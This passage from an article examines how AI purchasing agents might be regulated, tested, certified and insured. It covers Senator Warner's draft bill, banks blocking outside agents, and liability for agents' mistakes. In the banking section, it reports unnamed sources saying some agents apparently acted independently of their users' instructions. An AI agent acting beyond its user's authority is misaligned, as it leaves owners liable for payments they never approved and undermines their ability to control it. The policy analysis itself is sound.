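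The agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request, except any the user had told it to delete. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require records to connect across companies, so the customer with the unwanted shirt could still have no answer even with three accurate records.

Senator Warner's draft bill would give NIST 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist. The protocols or standards would cover limited and revocable delegation, the agent's identity and registration, auditable records, and cancelling an agent's authority in real time. Real-time cancellation would help an owner who demotes an agent while its old mandate is still valid. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observed that the prerequisites the draft relies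 on were not yet in place.

The draft requires an agent to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, but it requires no test of competence and sets no failure rate or method of measuring one. A provider may register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, during which an agent whose supplier releases a model every three months could change twice.

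Certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the agent's legal duties and periodically assess agents against them. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would treat the agent as compliant until someone showed otherwise, according to an analysis of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Since the duties include skill, a certifier could test whether an agent rejects duplicate invoices. It could also rely on a review of the provider's procedures, and that certificate would carry the same presumption.

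Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent acts without authority. The bill would only create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and mistakes.

### Banks that block outside agents

Many banks avoid these disputes by keeping other companies' agents out. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan bars outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them.

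Customers often give an agent access to their accounts by sharing their login, which most banks' rules forbid. According to Mills's sources, many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an action. One executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether an agent had the user's permission or had gone rogue. Mills also reports, from unnamed sources, that some banks had seen agents apparently act independently of instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) quotes a person in the industry who said that payments can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the login, which agrees with Goodwin's reading of the law.

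The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks outside agents that try to log in. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the number of attempts was small and that Schwab wanted control over authentication "and the experience". *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances and research but not move money.

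Banks also have a commercial reason to be strict. The same article cites Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who warned that agents could move customers' cash from current accounts paying about 0.1% to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would gain between $320 and $490 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the worry completely overblown. Even so, the possible loss of deposits makes banks poor judges of which agents customers should be allowed to use.

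None of these reported policies depends on an agent's skill, so an agent that has passed 5,990 invoice tests gets the same refusal as one that has passed none. A certificate of competence wouldn't remove the banks' main objection, because they first need to know which agent is acting and whether the customer sent it. For now, the workshop could give its agent a virtual card with a spending limit, a list of sellers and an expiry date, a suggestion from the payments processor FIS that Cross describes.

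### Who could test the agent

The developer of an agent is the obvious candidate to certify it, because the developer knows the software, can run thousands of test cases cheaply and can test each new version before release. But the developer also earns money when customers give the agent more authority, so it has reason to choose easy cases and publish the best of several runs. The same concern applies to Microsoft's assessment of its own toolkit.

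The principal has the better motive, because the principal usually bears the loss, but the workshop lacks scale. With 600 payments a year averaging $40 and an error rate of 1%, it would lose about $240 a year. If each realistic test case costs $5 to write, the 2,995 cases needed to support a $1,000 limit would cost about $15,000, which is too much to spend to avoid that loss. If a thousand workshops shared the cases, each workshop would pay about $15.

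A payment network could spread the cost even more widely. Visa already makes providers register, so it could make them pass a test too, and it can see which agents' purchases lead to disputes. But networks earn fees even on bad payments, while merchants or customers bear most of the losses. Owners also won't dispute overpayments they don't notice.

An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes wants to know how often it makes them. If an agent fails one of 80 tests, the insurer can't rule out a failure rate of 5.8%, which would cost the workshop $1,392 a year. After 2,995 clean cases, the upper bound on that yearly cost is $24. An insurer would set its premium nearer to its best estimate than to either of these upper bounds, but better evidence should lower the price. However, one seller's trick may work on every copy of an agent, so a thousand insured workshops could make claims in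 the same week. The insurer might therefore prefer low coverage limits and long lists of exclusions to paying for tests.

Some insurance for AI products already involves testing. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents, and insurance for agents that meet it. The standard includes outside tests of whether an agent resists attacks, invents facts or misuses its tools. The same year, Armilla worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London to introduce cover for AI products that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. At launch, neither scheme graded purchasing skills separately or used the results to set a spending limit.

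An independent auditor could do that grading without selling the agent or processing its payments. The weak point is usually who pays, because a strict auditor loses business to a lenient one if developers choose and pay their auditors. The Senate draft would bar the FTC from recognising a certification body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A body that got all its income in equal shares from three companies it certified would still satisfy that rule. Having sellers, banks or insurers pay for some of the audits would help more, as would requiring the auditor to publish failures as well as passes.

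The best option for a small firm seems to be an independent tester whose results an insurer relies on. The insurer loses money if the tests are too easy, and the tester's other customers share the cost of writing the test cases. The owner would still have to choose the ceiling and test the agent on a few of the workshop's own invoices.

### Whether liability would be enough

A simpler proposal is to make developers pay for their agents' mistakes and let them decide how much to test. 财联社 reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a congressional committee in September 2026 that AI laboratories should get no immunity from liability, and that making developers responsible for their products was the best way to ensure safety.

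This makes economic sense up to a point. Suppose a developer has 10,000 customers like the workshop and has to cover all their losses. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would save it $2.16 million a year, far more than the $15,000 cost of a set of test cases. The developer also knows where its agent is weak and can change the tests faster than any regulator. A fixed certification exam might encourage developers to train for it.

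But the developer has to bear the losses first. Current US rules leave most of them with customers and merchants. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, has said that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that decision. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced in October 2026, would extend liability to developers and operators whose agents cause hacking damage. As Cross describes it, the bill would not cover an agent whose only mistake is buying the wrong hinges.

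Small losses also rarely produce claims. If only one bad payment in twenty led to a successful claim, the developer's saving would fall from $2.16 million to $108,000. That would still pay for the test cases, so even weak liability may be enough to get an agent tested. But it might not pay for fixing the problems the tests find, which can cost far more. A start-up may also have too little money to pay its customers' claims.

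The stronger objection is that liability gives a developer reasons to test but not to share the results. A developer that records a 2% failure rate on altered invoices has created evidence that a customer's lawyer could use. It may prefer to keep the result private, or not to run that test. The owner then has to choose between a $200 limit and a $2,000 one, before anything goes wrong, without the developer's test results.

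A contract could connect the two approaches. As an illustration, the provider might agree to cover a failed payment of x dollars up to the limit A that independent tests support:

provider pays min(x, A), and the owner pays the rest.

If the tests support a $200 limit but the owner allows $2,000, a failed $1,500 payment costs the provider $200 and the owner $1,300. If the tests support $2,000, the provider covers the full $1,500. Under this split, an inflated test result would cost the provider money, and an owner who ignored the result would bear the extra risk. The owner should probably also pay the first $20 of each loss, to have a reason to keep checking deliveries.
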